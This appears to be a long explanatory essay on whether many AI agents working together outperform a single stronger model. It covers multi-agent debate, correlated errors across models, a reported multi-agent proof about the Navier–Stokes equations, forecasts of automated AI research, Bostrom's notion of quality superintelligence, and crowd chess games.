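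For now, these models are almost certainly too weak to rediscover anything important. Luo and colleagues tested them on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%. TypewriterLM got 27.9% and Talkie 35.6%, while a modern model with only 4 billion parameters got 51.6%. The questions use modern language and facts, which puts models trained on old text at a disadvantage. But if a model can barely do school science, we can't infer what larger models can do from its failure to find general relativity. It may also be impossible to make such a model much larger, because Talkie's training text is less than 2% the size of Llama 3's and the supply of pre-1930 text is limited.

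If one of these models succeeded, its developers would have to show that nothing modern had leaked into its training. Talkie can name the American president of 1936, six years after its cut-off. Scanned books come with library stamps, modern editors' notes and lines such as "Digitized by Google". Developers also usually teach a model to converse by showing it answers that modern people or models wrote. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues built each of TypewriterLM's example answers almost entirely from words in the historical passage it was based on.

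A developer can also give the answer away by asking the right question. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* is a version of a model trained on text from before 1900, further trained with reinforcement learning on questions about why the physics of that time can't explain radioactive decay or the way light knocks electrons out of metal. Physicists around 1900 had many puzzling observations and didn't know which would overturn their theories, so a developer who picks those out for the model has already done a good part of the discovering.

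For reasons like these, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* ranks rediscovery as weak evidence, rediscovery by a model with a historical training cut-off as better, and success on an unsolved problem as best, provided that someone records the human contributions before the result is known. The August bound was an open problem, so no leaked text could have contained the answer. By this standard it is much stronger evidence than anything a historical model has provided, although the account of who did what comes from Anthropic and was given after the result was known.

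### Arguments inside a single chain of thought

People usually test new ideas by arguing about them, and a model trained on their writing may have learned to do the same. Kim, Lai and colleagues claim in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) that reasoning models do well partly because they simulate a debate among several points of view.

The researchers looked for this debate by giving 8,262 problems to DeepSeek-R1 and to DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base model. They then used a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check the chains of thought for signs of conversation. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely to ask and answer its own questions, 21 points more likely to switch to another viewpoint and 19 points more likely to reconcile conflicting ones. On one chemistry problem, Gemini identified five voices in DeepSeek-R1's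 reasoning, including a sceptic who kept rechecking assumptions, but only one in DeepSeek-V3's.

The researchers tested the judge on transcripts of 1,196 real debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers were close to correct, and in debates between two people it assigned 82% of the words to the right person. So the judge can tell speakers apart when there are several. But it could also detect several speakers where there is only one, as it presumably would in a good novelist's dialogue.

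Kim and colleagues then examined a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They found a pattern of internal activity that appears when someone in a conversation expresses surprise or realisation, with words such as "Oh!". They amplified this pattern while the model attempted 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and its accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Suppressing the pattern lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

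Amplifying surprise made the model argue with itself more, but also check its work far more often. Amplifying other patterns linked to conversation helped much less. One chosen at random raised accuracy by only about 4 points more than a random pattern unrelated to conversation. I suspect most of the benefit comes from stopping to say "wait, that can't be right", which people also do when alone.

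Reinforcement learning can produce this habit even when the habit itself isn't rewarded. Kim and colleagues trained a base model with 3 billion parameters on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and its reasoning began to include self-questioning and comparisons between approaches. By step 120 of 250, it was using "we" to refer to itself. A copy first trained on invented dialogues improved faster than one first trained on monologues about the same problems, reaching 38% accuracy after 40 steps compared with 28%. The model trained on neither eventually caught up, but by then its reasoning also included back-and-forth argument.

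Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the voices are a group of simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion. One mind seems the better description, just as a mathematician who questions her own proof is still one person. The voices all come from the same weights, so they have the same knowledge and probably many of the same blind spots, and each can see everything the others have written. A second doctor's opinion is valuable because that doctor may know something the first doesn't, or at least make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured how much the voices differed in apparent personality and expertise. To show that a model contains something like a group, they would also have to show that some voices reliably get right what others get wrong.

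## Do many copies of a model reason better than one?

Many copies of a model can do more work than one, and together they can find an answer that each would find only rarely. They help much less when they all make the same mistake or lack the same idea. Unlike the voices in a single chain of thought, separate copies can work without seeing what the others have written, so a false start by one doesn't have to mislead the rest.

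### Four ways to combine agents

The simplest way to combine several agents is to give them the same task, let them work separately, and then merge their results by vote or have another agent choose among them. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), xAI's Grok 4 Heavy used a similar method, running several agents in parallel on one task. Agents working separately can't pass on each other's errors, but they may duplicate each other's work.

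In a debate, each agent answers, reads the other answers and revises its own, usually for two or three rounds. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023), three copies of ChatGPT debated arithmetic problems for two rounds, which raised accuracy from 67% to 82%. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found in *Debate or Vote* that simply taking a majority vote of the agents' answers produces most of the gain that people credit to debate. In their mathematical model, discussion doesn't change an agent's expected chance of being right, because the harm from bad arguments cancels out the benefit from good ones.

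A coordinator can also divide the work. Anthropic's Claude Code hands subtasks to subagents, and Claude used about 60 of them for its August result on the zeta function. Dividing the work avoids duplication, but a bad plan wastes every agent's effort. Finally, agents can exchange messages freely, with no fixed roles, as people do on an internet forum.

Most teams of AI agents in 2025 relied on elaborate prompts. Epoch AI expects developers to train agents to work together instead, so experiments with the 2025 teams may understate what later ones can do.

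### The case for a mixed group

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that deep breakthroughs will come from diverse groups of agents rather than one superintelligent agent. They expect a diverse group to search more widely, avoid settling on an answer too early, and let some members be cautious while others make bold guesses.

Research on stomach ulcers shows how a field can settle on an answer too early. For decades, researchers disagreed about whether excess acid or bacteria caused ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and most of the field moved on. A few dissenters kept pursuing the idea until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published decisive evidence for it in 1984. If every researcher had weighed the evidence in the same way, the field might never have reconsidered bacteria.

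For a mathematical argument, Singer and Garzino Demo turn to a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. A problem in their model has a set of possible solutions, each with a value. A solver starts from one solution and improves it until it gets stuck, and then another solver takes over. The theorem assumes that

- no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point,
- for every solution except the best, at least one available solver can improve it, and
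- one solver has a higher average score than all the others.

If a large enough pool of solvers is drawn at random, for some group size a random group will outperform a group of the pool's best individuals.

Suppose four solutions are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Solver P turns a solution worth 1 or 2 into the one worth 4, but gets stuck at 3. Solver Q can improve only the solution worth 3, turning it into the one worth 4. Averaged over the four starting solutions, P scores 3.75 and Q scores 2.75. A thousand copies of P still score 3.75, while P and Q together always reach 4.

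In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem needs a further assumption, that no two solutions have the same value. She argued that even the corrected version is nearly trivial, because its conclusion follows almost immediately from its assumptions. The pool is so large that it contains many duplicates, so the group of "best individuals" consists entirely of copies of one solver. By assumption, that solver gets stuck somewhere, while the random group is large enough that someone can help at every point. Hong and Page had also run a simulation in which random groups did slightly better than groups of the best solvers. Thompson attributed this to randomness rather than diversity, but Singer disputed her explanation in a 2019 paper.

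Thompson's point is a serious objection to using the theorem to compare a diverse committee with a committee of human experts, since human experts are not clones. It is less of a problem here, because the losing team in the theorem is a group of identical copies. Real copies of a language model have a slight advantage over that team, since chance affects what each one writes and a developer can give them different instructions. For example, the developer could tell one group of copies to assume that bacteria cause ulcers and another to assume that acid does, which would keep both ideas under consideration.

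A bigger problem is that the Hong–Page model assumes everyone can tell which of two solutions is better. A team writing a proof can use a proof checker to help judge its attempts. In most research, though, people disagree about which idea is most promising, and a member with a brilliant suggestion may fail to convince the others. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a sceptical blog post, points out that groups can become collectively stupid as well as collectively intelligent.

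### Why copies add less than different people

Averaging many estimates removes only the errors that the estimates don't share. Suppose *n* estimates are equally good, each with error variance σ², and the average correlation between the errors of any two is *r*. The variance of their mean is

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

An average of *m* independent estimates has variance σ²/*m*, so the *n* correlated ones are worth

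*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. At *r* = 0.3, ten estimates are worth 2.7 independent ones and 1,000 are worth about 3.3. A million would also be worth about 3.3, because the value can never exceed 1/*r*. Making the errors less alike helps far more than adding members. At *r* = 0.01, the same 1,000 estimates would be worth 91.

Even models from different companies make very similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they had different designs and developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025)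 found the same trend. For the nine voting models in the 2026 test described earlier, the "two effective votes" in the paper's title would correspond to a correlation of about 0.44.

Similar habits also limit the ideas a group comes up with. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers described time as a river or a weaver. Copies of one model presumably resemble each other even more than different models do, since they have the same weights.

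The formula underestimates how well many copies do on problems with checkable answers, where one success is enough, just as it is when a single model makes many attempts. But adding copies doesn't help if none of them can produce the necessary idea. The benefit therefore depends on whether one copy fails by chance or because it lacks something that all the others lack too.

### Experiments with groups of agents

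*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by researchers at Google, MIT and elsewhere, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers kept the tools and token budgets the same, so that a team couldn't score higher simply by using more computing power. On a financial analysis task that splits easily into parts, a team with a coordinator scored 80.9% higher than a single agent, in relative terms. On a web browsing task, letting agents communicate freely with each other raised the score by 9.2%, while using a coordinator raised it by 0.2%. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

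The researchers also found that teams brought little or no benefit once a single agent could solve about 45% of a task. Errors multiplied 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator that could catch some of them. The exact percentages will change with newer models and different tasks, but the pattern is more likely to last because, with a fixed token budget, agents that message each other have fewer tokens left for the task.

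A much more optimistic result comes from Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration*. They measured how well 71 base models predicted a collection of texts, then imagined an "oracle" that picks, for each text, whichever model in a group predicts it best. With *P* as the total number of parameters in billions, they fitted the loss of the best single models and the best groups as

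single model: *L* = 1.11/*P*^0.358 + 2.21

group: *L* = 2.02/*P*^0.350 + 1.25

At a total of 1 billion parameters, the two formulas give almost the same loss, 3.32 for the single model and 3.27 for the group. At 100 billion, they give 2.42 and 1.65. The single model's predicted loss never falls below 2.21, however large it becomes, while the group's can approach 1.25.

These numbers don't show that a real team could do this. Lu and colleagues stress that their oracle is a best case, not a system anyone could run, because it selects the best model after all of them have been scored. Adding a model can never make the oracle's result worse, so part of the gain is guaranteed. The experiment also measures how well models predict text, which is a poor guide to how well they reason.

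Its most relevant finding is that pairs of models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, did better than pairs from the same family. This fits the argument for diversity, but the mixed pairs had an advantage because Lu and colleagues chose the best from 1,979 mixed pairs and only 506 same-family pairs. A group of identical base models would gain nothing from the oracle, because every copy gives a text the same probability.

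*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied unorganised agents on MoltBook, a social network where over two million AI agents write posts and comment on one another's. The researchers added their own agents, which looked like ordinary members but posted tasks with known answers. The hardest tasks were exam questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very difficult benchmark. Others required members to combine information from several contributors, and the easiest only required something like continuing a count.

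The society did far worse on the hard questions than a leading model does alone. Most posts that required combining information got no reply, although agents that did respond often combined it correctly. Even most of the counting posts went unanswered. Discussions across the platform rarely went beyond a single reply, and Li and colleagues compare it to a bulletin board.

This refutes the idea that a large enough crowd of agents becomes intelligent as a group on its own. It is weak evidence against organised teams, since MoltBook's agents had no common goal and no reason to answer, and people on a social network would also do poorly under those conditions.

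### OpenAI's 10,000 agents

The most impressive result from a large group of agents so far is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density that can't be compressed, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = ν∆*u* − ∇*p* + *f*,  ∇ · *u* = 0

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and *f* any outside force, such as stirring. Mathematicians have wondered for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

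The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem has four versions, and a solution to any one counts. Versions A and B require a proof that the flow stays smooth when there is no outside force. Versions C and D require an example in which smoothness breaks down, and they allow a smooth outside force. The fluid fills all of space in A and C and repeats periodically in B and D. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D for a fluid that starts at rest and always has finite energy.

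The hard part is keeping the force smooth. It's easy to write down a flow that blows up and then use the equations to calculate the force that would produce it, but ordinarily that force would blow up too, which the rules don't allow. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. The terms on both sides of the equation become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

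OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents found the proof. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, the company set a new internal model to work on all the unsolved ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message other agents in their group. Staff gave versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem to some groups and versions C and D to others.

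Staff also gave the agents some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found a blow-up with no outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts. They encouraged different groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the best ideas from each group, and passed them on. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched to it.

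The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Staff moved many agents into the group partway through, so the full group probably didn't work on the problem for all 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens, over 4,000 times as many as Claude used for its August result. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, or roughly one for every 48,000 tokens, so they spent most of their effort on their own work rather than on talking to each other. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Willison, a programmer and blogger, calculated that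 the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices.

### The dispute over credit

The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on related equations with several companies' models. They had proved that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force, which did not solve a prize problem. They announced this late on 7 September, sooner than planned, because word of their progress had reached OpenAI. OpenAI published about 12 hours later. It acknowledges that their result on the Euler equations with a force came first, and it doesn't intend to claim the Clay prize.

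Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's system had benefited from drafts that he and Alpöge had kept in Codex. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. In its announcement, it concedes that de-identified data derived from their use of its products may have helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI has also said that an internal investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts, including through training, but outsiders can't check either statement.

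Both teams also owe a great deal to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain who worked without AI. They had built blow-ups by adding together an infinite series of smooth flows, but this required a force that wasn't smooth. According to Quanta Magazine, the remaining step was to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

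The agents had human help. The literature already contained a promising method, a rumour had persuaded their managers that such problems were within reach, and staff moved the agents to the right problem and circulated their best ideas. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own paper describes the result as the work of mathematicians and AI models together.

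### What has been checked

Lean has accepted a proof of the theorem, but it differs from the proof in OpenAI's paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) report several mismatches. In one lemma, OpenAI's paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean code needs *m* + 5. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, by a different argument.

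Bastounis and colleagues give a simple example of how this can happen. The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and asked for a Lean version. The model fixed the mistake and produced a valid Lean proof, which showed that the statement was true but did not support their original argument.

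They don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore looks secure, but mathematicians still have to check the written argument, which they hope to learn from. The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would not rush its review.

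OpenAI's theorem does not cover the case with no outside force. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a blow-up in that case too. Understanding AI calls this a stronger result than OpenAI's. Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet released the numerical data file that others need to check a key step.

### Speed or intelligence?

Ramez Naam argues that more agents mostly add speed. A larger group gets through more problems in a day, but in the experiments he has seen, its ability to solve harder problems soon levels off. Naam compares several ways results could grow with the number of agents. Doubling the results takes twice as many agents if growth is proportional, four times as many if results grow with the square root, and 1,024 times as many if they grow with the tenth root. If growth is logarithmic, each doubling of the group adds only a fixed amount. Naam thinks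 the clearest evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic growth or worse.

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, make very different assumptions about the effect of adding researchers. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson conclude that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort needed to improve it is growing, so automated research could speed itself up. In their illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

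Whether AI research speeds up or slows down can depend on how much extra agents add to a group's output. Suppose a group of AI agents produces 10 units of research a month, and doubling the efficiency of AI software takes 10 units. The same computers can then run twice as many agents, but each doubling takes 20% more research than the last, so the next two take 12 and 14.4 units. If output doubles with the number of agents, the first three doublings take 1 month, 0.6 months and 0.36 months, and progress accelerates rapidly. If each doubling of the group adds only 1 unit a month, they take 1, 1.09 and 1.2 months, and progress slows down.

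Naam admits that there is less experimental data than he would like. His evidence is also limited because scores on a fixed test have to level off as they approach 100%, and most of today's agents haven't had much training in teamwork. AI research involves many separate experiments as well as a few very hard ideas, so greater speed alone might bring a lot of progress. But the forecasts assume the figure that matters most. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly argues that such forecasts need to establish how much research effort people or machines can usefully apply at the same time. Eth and Davidson themselves count limited computing power for experiments as a major obstacle.

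Dario Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" can hide this disagreement. As Naam points out, Amodei imagines millions of minds, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner. Even a single copy would then be capable of superhuman reasoning.

### A comparison nobody has made

OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with 10,000 agents, but it reports no run with fewer, so it's unclear whether that many were necessary. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would need about 41 years to write 130 billion tokens, so using many agents certainly saved time if the work required that many tokens. But perhaps 100 agents with the newest version of the model and the Euler solution in their prompts would have found the proof in a week.

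The result doesn't show that the agents gained anything from working together, either. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the proof by itself, at least one of ten thousand agents that never exchanged a message would find it about 63% of the time. The messages and shared ideas may have been essential, but one success isn't enough to establish that, especially when the model, the prompts and the number of agents all changed along the way.

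Testing this would require giving the same model the same unsolved problem three times, with the same total number of tokens each time. The first run would use a single agent with a very long time to think, the second would use thousands of agents that can't communicate, and the third would let those agents communicate. If the isolated agents did as well as the connected ones, the group would just be a way of making more attempts. If only the connected agents succeeded, that would be good evidence that a collective can reason better than its members. Using problems as hard as Navier–Stokes would cost millions of dollars each time, but the Euler problem took only about 100 agents and two days, so a large company could easily afford a smaller version of the experiment.

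## What could one better mind do that a large group of lesser minds could not?

A better mind could take a step in reasoning that no member of the group can take. If a problem doesn't require such a step, a large enough group can usually solve it too, though perhaps much more slowly. Nobody has compared one better AI with a large group of lesser ones on a problem as hard as Navier–Stokes, so the arguments rely mostly on evidence from animals, chess games, companies and human history.

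### Bostrom's case for quality

Bostrom argues mainly by comparison with other animals. A million chimpanzees couldn't design a bridge, however long they had and however well they cooperated. He thinks there may likewise be problems that a better mind could solve but no number of humans could.

People can lack a single mental ability too. Someone with face blindness can see eyes and noses clearly, and may be very intelligent, but can't recognise a friend by their face. A hundred face-blind people could try to match faces by measuring them, while most of us need only a glance. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that there may be useful talents that no human has. We would find it hard to notice that we lacked them, since we have never met anyone who had them.

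Even among humans, numbers can be a poor substitute for quality. Bostrom gives the example of Marcel Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*, which an office building full of hack writers probably could not produce, though they could write far more pages than Proust did.

*Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's distinction between a system's "direct reach", what it can do itself, and its "indirect reach", what it can do by first building something else. Ten people who can't lift a 20-tonne beam can build a crane that lifts it. Similarly, a group of human-level agents that couldn't solve a problem might eventually design a better mind that could. Genewein and colleagues include large groups of agents and AI that improves AI among their four pathways to superintelligence, and stress that these may operate at the same time.

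"Eventually" could be a long time, though, and designing a better mind might itself require an insight that the group can't have. Trial and error can sometimes replace insight, as it did when evolution produced human brains, but that took hundreds of millions of years.

Bostrom also thinks that a collective may become a single better mind if its members are integrated tightly enough. The two halves of a human brain, which we think of as one mind, exchange signals through roughly 200 million nerve fibres, while two people in conversation exchange a few words a second. Today's AI agents mostly exchange text, as people do, but developers could let them share internal activity or changes to their weights. That would remove some of the usual limits on groups, but it would probably also make the agents' mistakes more alike, which is a disadvantage if the group depends on its members checking each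 other.

### Is a better mind just a faster one with more memory?

One objection to Bostrom is that quality isn't a separate form of superintelligence. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation by following instructions. A superintelligent program is a computation, so a person could work out by hand everything it would write. The program would then seem to differ from the person only in speed and memory.

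A group of people could in principle do a language model's arithmetic by hand, but it would take far too long. Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, needs about 140 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token. A person who spent ten seconds on each operation would need about 44,000 years per token. A billion people would need about 23 minutes per token, even if they divided the arithmetic perfectly and lost no time passing results to each other.

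The objection also holds only if the person already has the program. A beginner who carried out a chess program's instructions by hand would make brilliant moves without understanding them. Without the instructions, the beginner would play badly, and thinking a thousand times faster wouldn't help much. A difference in quality between two minds is a difference in their methods. A group could adopt the better method only after discovering it, so the group's advantage would come from indirect reach.

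A commenter on AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* argues that if many human-level minds were organised cleverly enough, their interactions could emulate a greater mind. The billion people doing Chinchilla's arithmetic show that this is possible in principle, but they would be working as calculators, and their own intelligence would contribute almost nothing. Nobody knows how to organise the ordinary conversations of intelligent people so that they emulate a much better thinker.

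The objection weakens the comparison with animals. Unlike chimpanzees, people can follow an arbitrary list of written instructions, so humans may have crossed a threshold that other animals haven't, and a better mind might have no similar threshold left to cross. However, at 44,000 years per token, no one would get an answer within their lifetime.

### Which tasks can a group divide?

Groups do best when they can split a task into parts and work on them at the same time. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that a group can gain. If a share *s* of the work has to be done in sequence and *n* equally fast workers divide the rest perfectly, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

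1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

Suppose a job takes one worker 100 hours, and 5 of those hours consist of steps that each depend on the one before. If 95 workers split the other 95 hours of work, that part takes one hour and the whole job takes 6, which is about 17 times as fast. No group, however large, could finish in less than 5 hours, or 20 times as fast as one worker. A single worker who thought 100 times as fast would finish in one hour, because the sequential steps would speed up too.

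Amdahl's law is less discouraging if a larger group takes on a larger job. Writing the questions for a census takes about as long for a village as for a country, but counting the people takes far longer for a country. The sequential part, writing the questions, is therefore a much smaller share of the work in a national census, and thousands of census takers are useful. The law also covers only how long a job takes, assuming that someone in the group can do each step. It doesn't apply to a problem with a step that is too hard for everyone.

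Dividing the work has other drawbacks, so *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind could do anything a comparable collective could, at least as well. Someone who searches the internet ten times as fast finds a fact in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side may find it only slightly sooner than one person would. It acknowledges that a group also brings different knowledge and approaches, but argues that one fast mind could try different approaches in turn. A language model may find it hard to vary its approach this way, since even models from different companies tend to produce the same ideas and mistakes.

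As a group grows, its members spend more of their time communicating. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 1,000 people form 499,500. Managers and summaries reduce the number of conversations but leave out details. A commenter in the same reading group on Bostrom's book points out that scientists have limited attention for each other's papers. A researcher who reads 200 papers a year covers half of a field that publishes 400, but only 0.5% of one that publishes 40,000, where two findings that belong together may never reach the same reader. A language model can take in far more of the literature than any person.

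Some insights also require several pieces to come together in one mind. A pun works only for someone who knows both meanings of a word. If two friends know one meaning each, neither will get the pun until one explains their meaning to the other, who then knows both. People can share knowledge this way as long as one person can hold everything the insight requires in mind.

Mathematicians get around this limit by proving lemmas, intermediate results that others can use without going through the proofs again. About a hundred mathematicians worked on the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to more than 10,000 pages. A group can therefore prove something that hardly anyone could hold in mind at once. But somebody first has to see how to divide the problem, and that can be the hardest step.

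### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played an online game against a "World Team" that anyone could join. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries. They had a day to vote on each move, with advice from four coaches aged 14 to 19. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

The World Team chose its moves by vote, and on one occasion 2.4% of the ballots were for illegal moves, yet it played far better than most people would expect. Kasparov said he had put more energy into this game than any other in his career. In *Kasparov versus the World*, Nielsen sees the game as convincing evidence that large groups can solve creative problems well beyond the ability of any member. He also points out that Kasparov could read much of his opponents' discussion. The former champion Anatoly Karpov had earlier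 crushed a World Team that was organised very differently.

Nielsen gives much of the credit to one of the coaches, 15-year-old Irina Krush. She searched the team's forum for good ideas and built a public tree of possible moves, with the best arguments for and against them. From move 10 to move 50, the team always played the move she recommended. *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) describes how several people developed one of the team's strongest moves. A forum member known as "Yasha" suggested it, others worked out the details, and a grandmaster spent a night checking the variations that worried Krush.

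However, *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) reports that a core of only 10 to 20 people did the regular unofficial analysis, while 90% to 95% of voters saw only the coaches' recommendations. A chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay explained that the weak voters did little harm because their bad votes were scattered over many moves, so the experts' choice could still win. He thought that at one move a day, two grandmasters analysing together would be about equal to Kasparov, and three would be favourites. The slow pace also took away some of Kasparov's advantages, since his opponents could look up openings and move pieces on a board instead of calculating in their heads.

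Being a group hurt the World Team near the end. At move 51, the move most analysts wanted narrowly lost the vote, and some people claimed to have stuffed the ballot box. *Black's Draw With 51...Ka1*, a later analysis, finds that the analysts' move would have held the draw. At move 52, two other coaches recommended a different move from Krush's, and theirs won the vote. Marko and Haworth date the losing mistake to move 54. At move 58, an email failure kept Krush's recommendation off the site, and the team chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly.

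A larger crowd has since done better. In 2025 more than 143,000 people held Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, to a draw in a game that lasted six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). The crowd came within 700 votes of losing a piece on move five, when 35% chose a blunder (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). Size alone doesn't explain the result, since the former champion Viswanathan Anand had checkmated a team of about 70,000 the year before (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*).

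These games show that a well-coordinated group can come close to a mind somewhat better than its members', but not that it could match a much better one. The commenter on Nielsen's essay put Kasparov only 300 to 400 rating points above Krush. A player with a 350-point lead should score about 88%, counting a draw as half a win. The best chess programs lead the best humans by roughly 800 points, which gives an expected score of 99%, and no crowd of unaided people has come close to overcoming a gap that large.

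### Are companies superintelligent?

Some writers think we already live with superintelligent groups. Kuipers (2012) calls corporations artificial creatures that take part in our society as intelligent agents. The video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* presents the argument that corporations are a kind of superintelligence, because they outperform individuals at many mental tasks and pursue goals of their own.

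The best-known reply, *Corporations vs. superintelligences* on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, accepts that companies are superhuman at work that many people can share. Boeing, for example, can design a much better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could. But a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 could have let its strongest player choose the moves, and it probably wouldn't have played much better than that player, so it would have lost to the world champion.

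Arbital argues that business strategy is more like Go than aircraft design. Companies often have worse strategies than their smartest employee would choose, and outsiders can often see a better plan. A company also doesn't think faster than its staff, because "speed does not parallelize". *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the US retailer Target. An employee can react immediately, but only with procedures the company may have taken months or years to work out.

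Arbital also cites Kasparov's victory over the World Team as evidence. This is weaker evidence than the Go example, because the World Team came close to a draw and a later team drew with Carlsen. Still, a superintelligence should play far above the best individual, and neither team did. AISafety.info similarly concludes that companies are superintelligent only in a limited sense.

A company of AI agents would lack some of these weaknesses. Human employees have careers to protect, take years to train and can't read a colleague's 300-page report in seconds. Arbital itself lists perfectly cooperative copies among the advantages an AI could have over a company.

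Ten thousand copies of a Go program could each examine different continuations and combine the results, which usually produces a better move than one copy could find in the same time. People could in principle do this too, but collecting thousands of judgements for every move would be too slow. Arbital's argument is therefore stronger for human organisations than for groups of machines. Even so, the copies would gain little from working together if none of them could tell a good position from a bad one.

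### Does human intelligence come from culture?

Bostrom's comparison with animals suggests that humans achieve more because we have better brains. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that most of our advantage comes from culture, the tools and knowledge that people copy from one another and gradually improve. On his account, a large, well-connected population is a "collective brain" that can find solutions none of its members could have invented alone.

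*Limits to Learning*, a forum post that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, gives two examples. European explorers starved in the Arctic, where the Inuit knew how to build shelters, make suitable clothes and hunt the local animals. Romans used clumsy numerals for centuries, although they were presumably no less intelligent than the people who developed the decimal system.

Henrich also has a mathematical model of how a population's size affects its skills. In each generation, *N* learners copy the most skilled person. The typical learner falls short by an amount α, but results vary, and a few learners do better than the person they copied. If β measures that variation, the skill of the best person changes on average by

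−α + β × (0.58 + ln *N*)

With α = 7 and β = 1, a population of 100 loses about 1.8 units of skill per generation, while a population of 1,000 gains about 0.5. Henrich used the model to explain why tools in Tasmania became simpler after rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia, though other researchers dispute that explanation.

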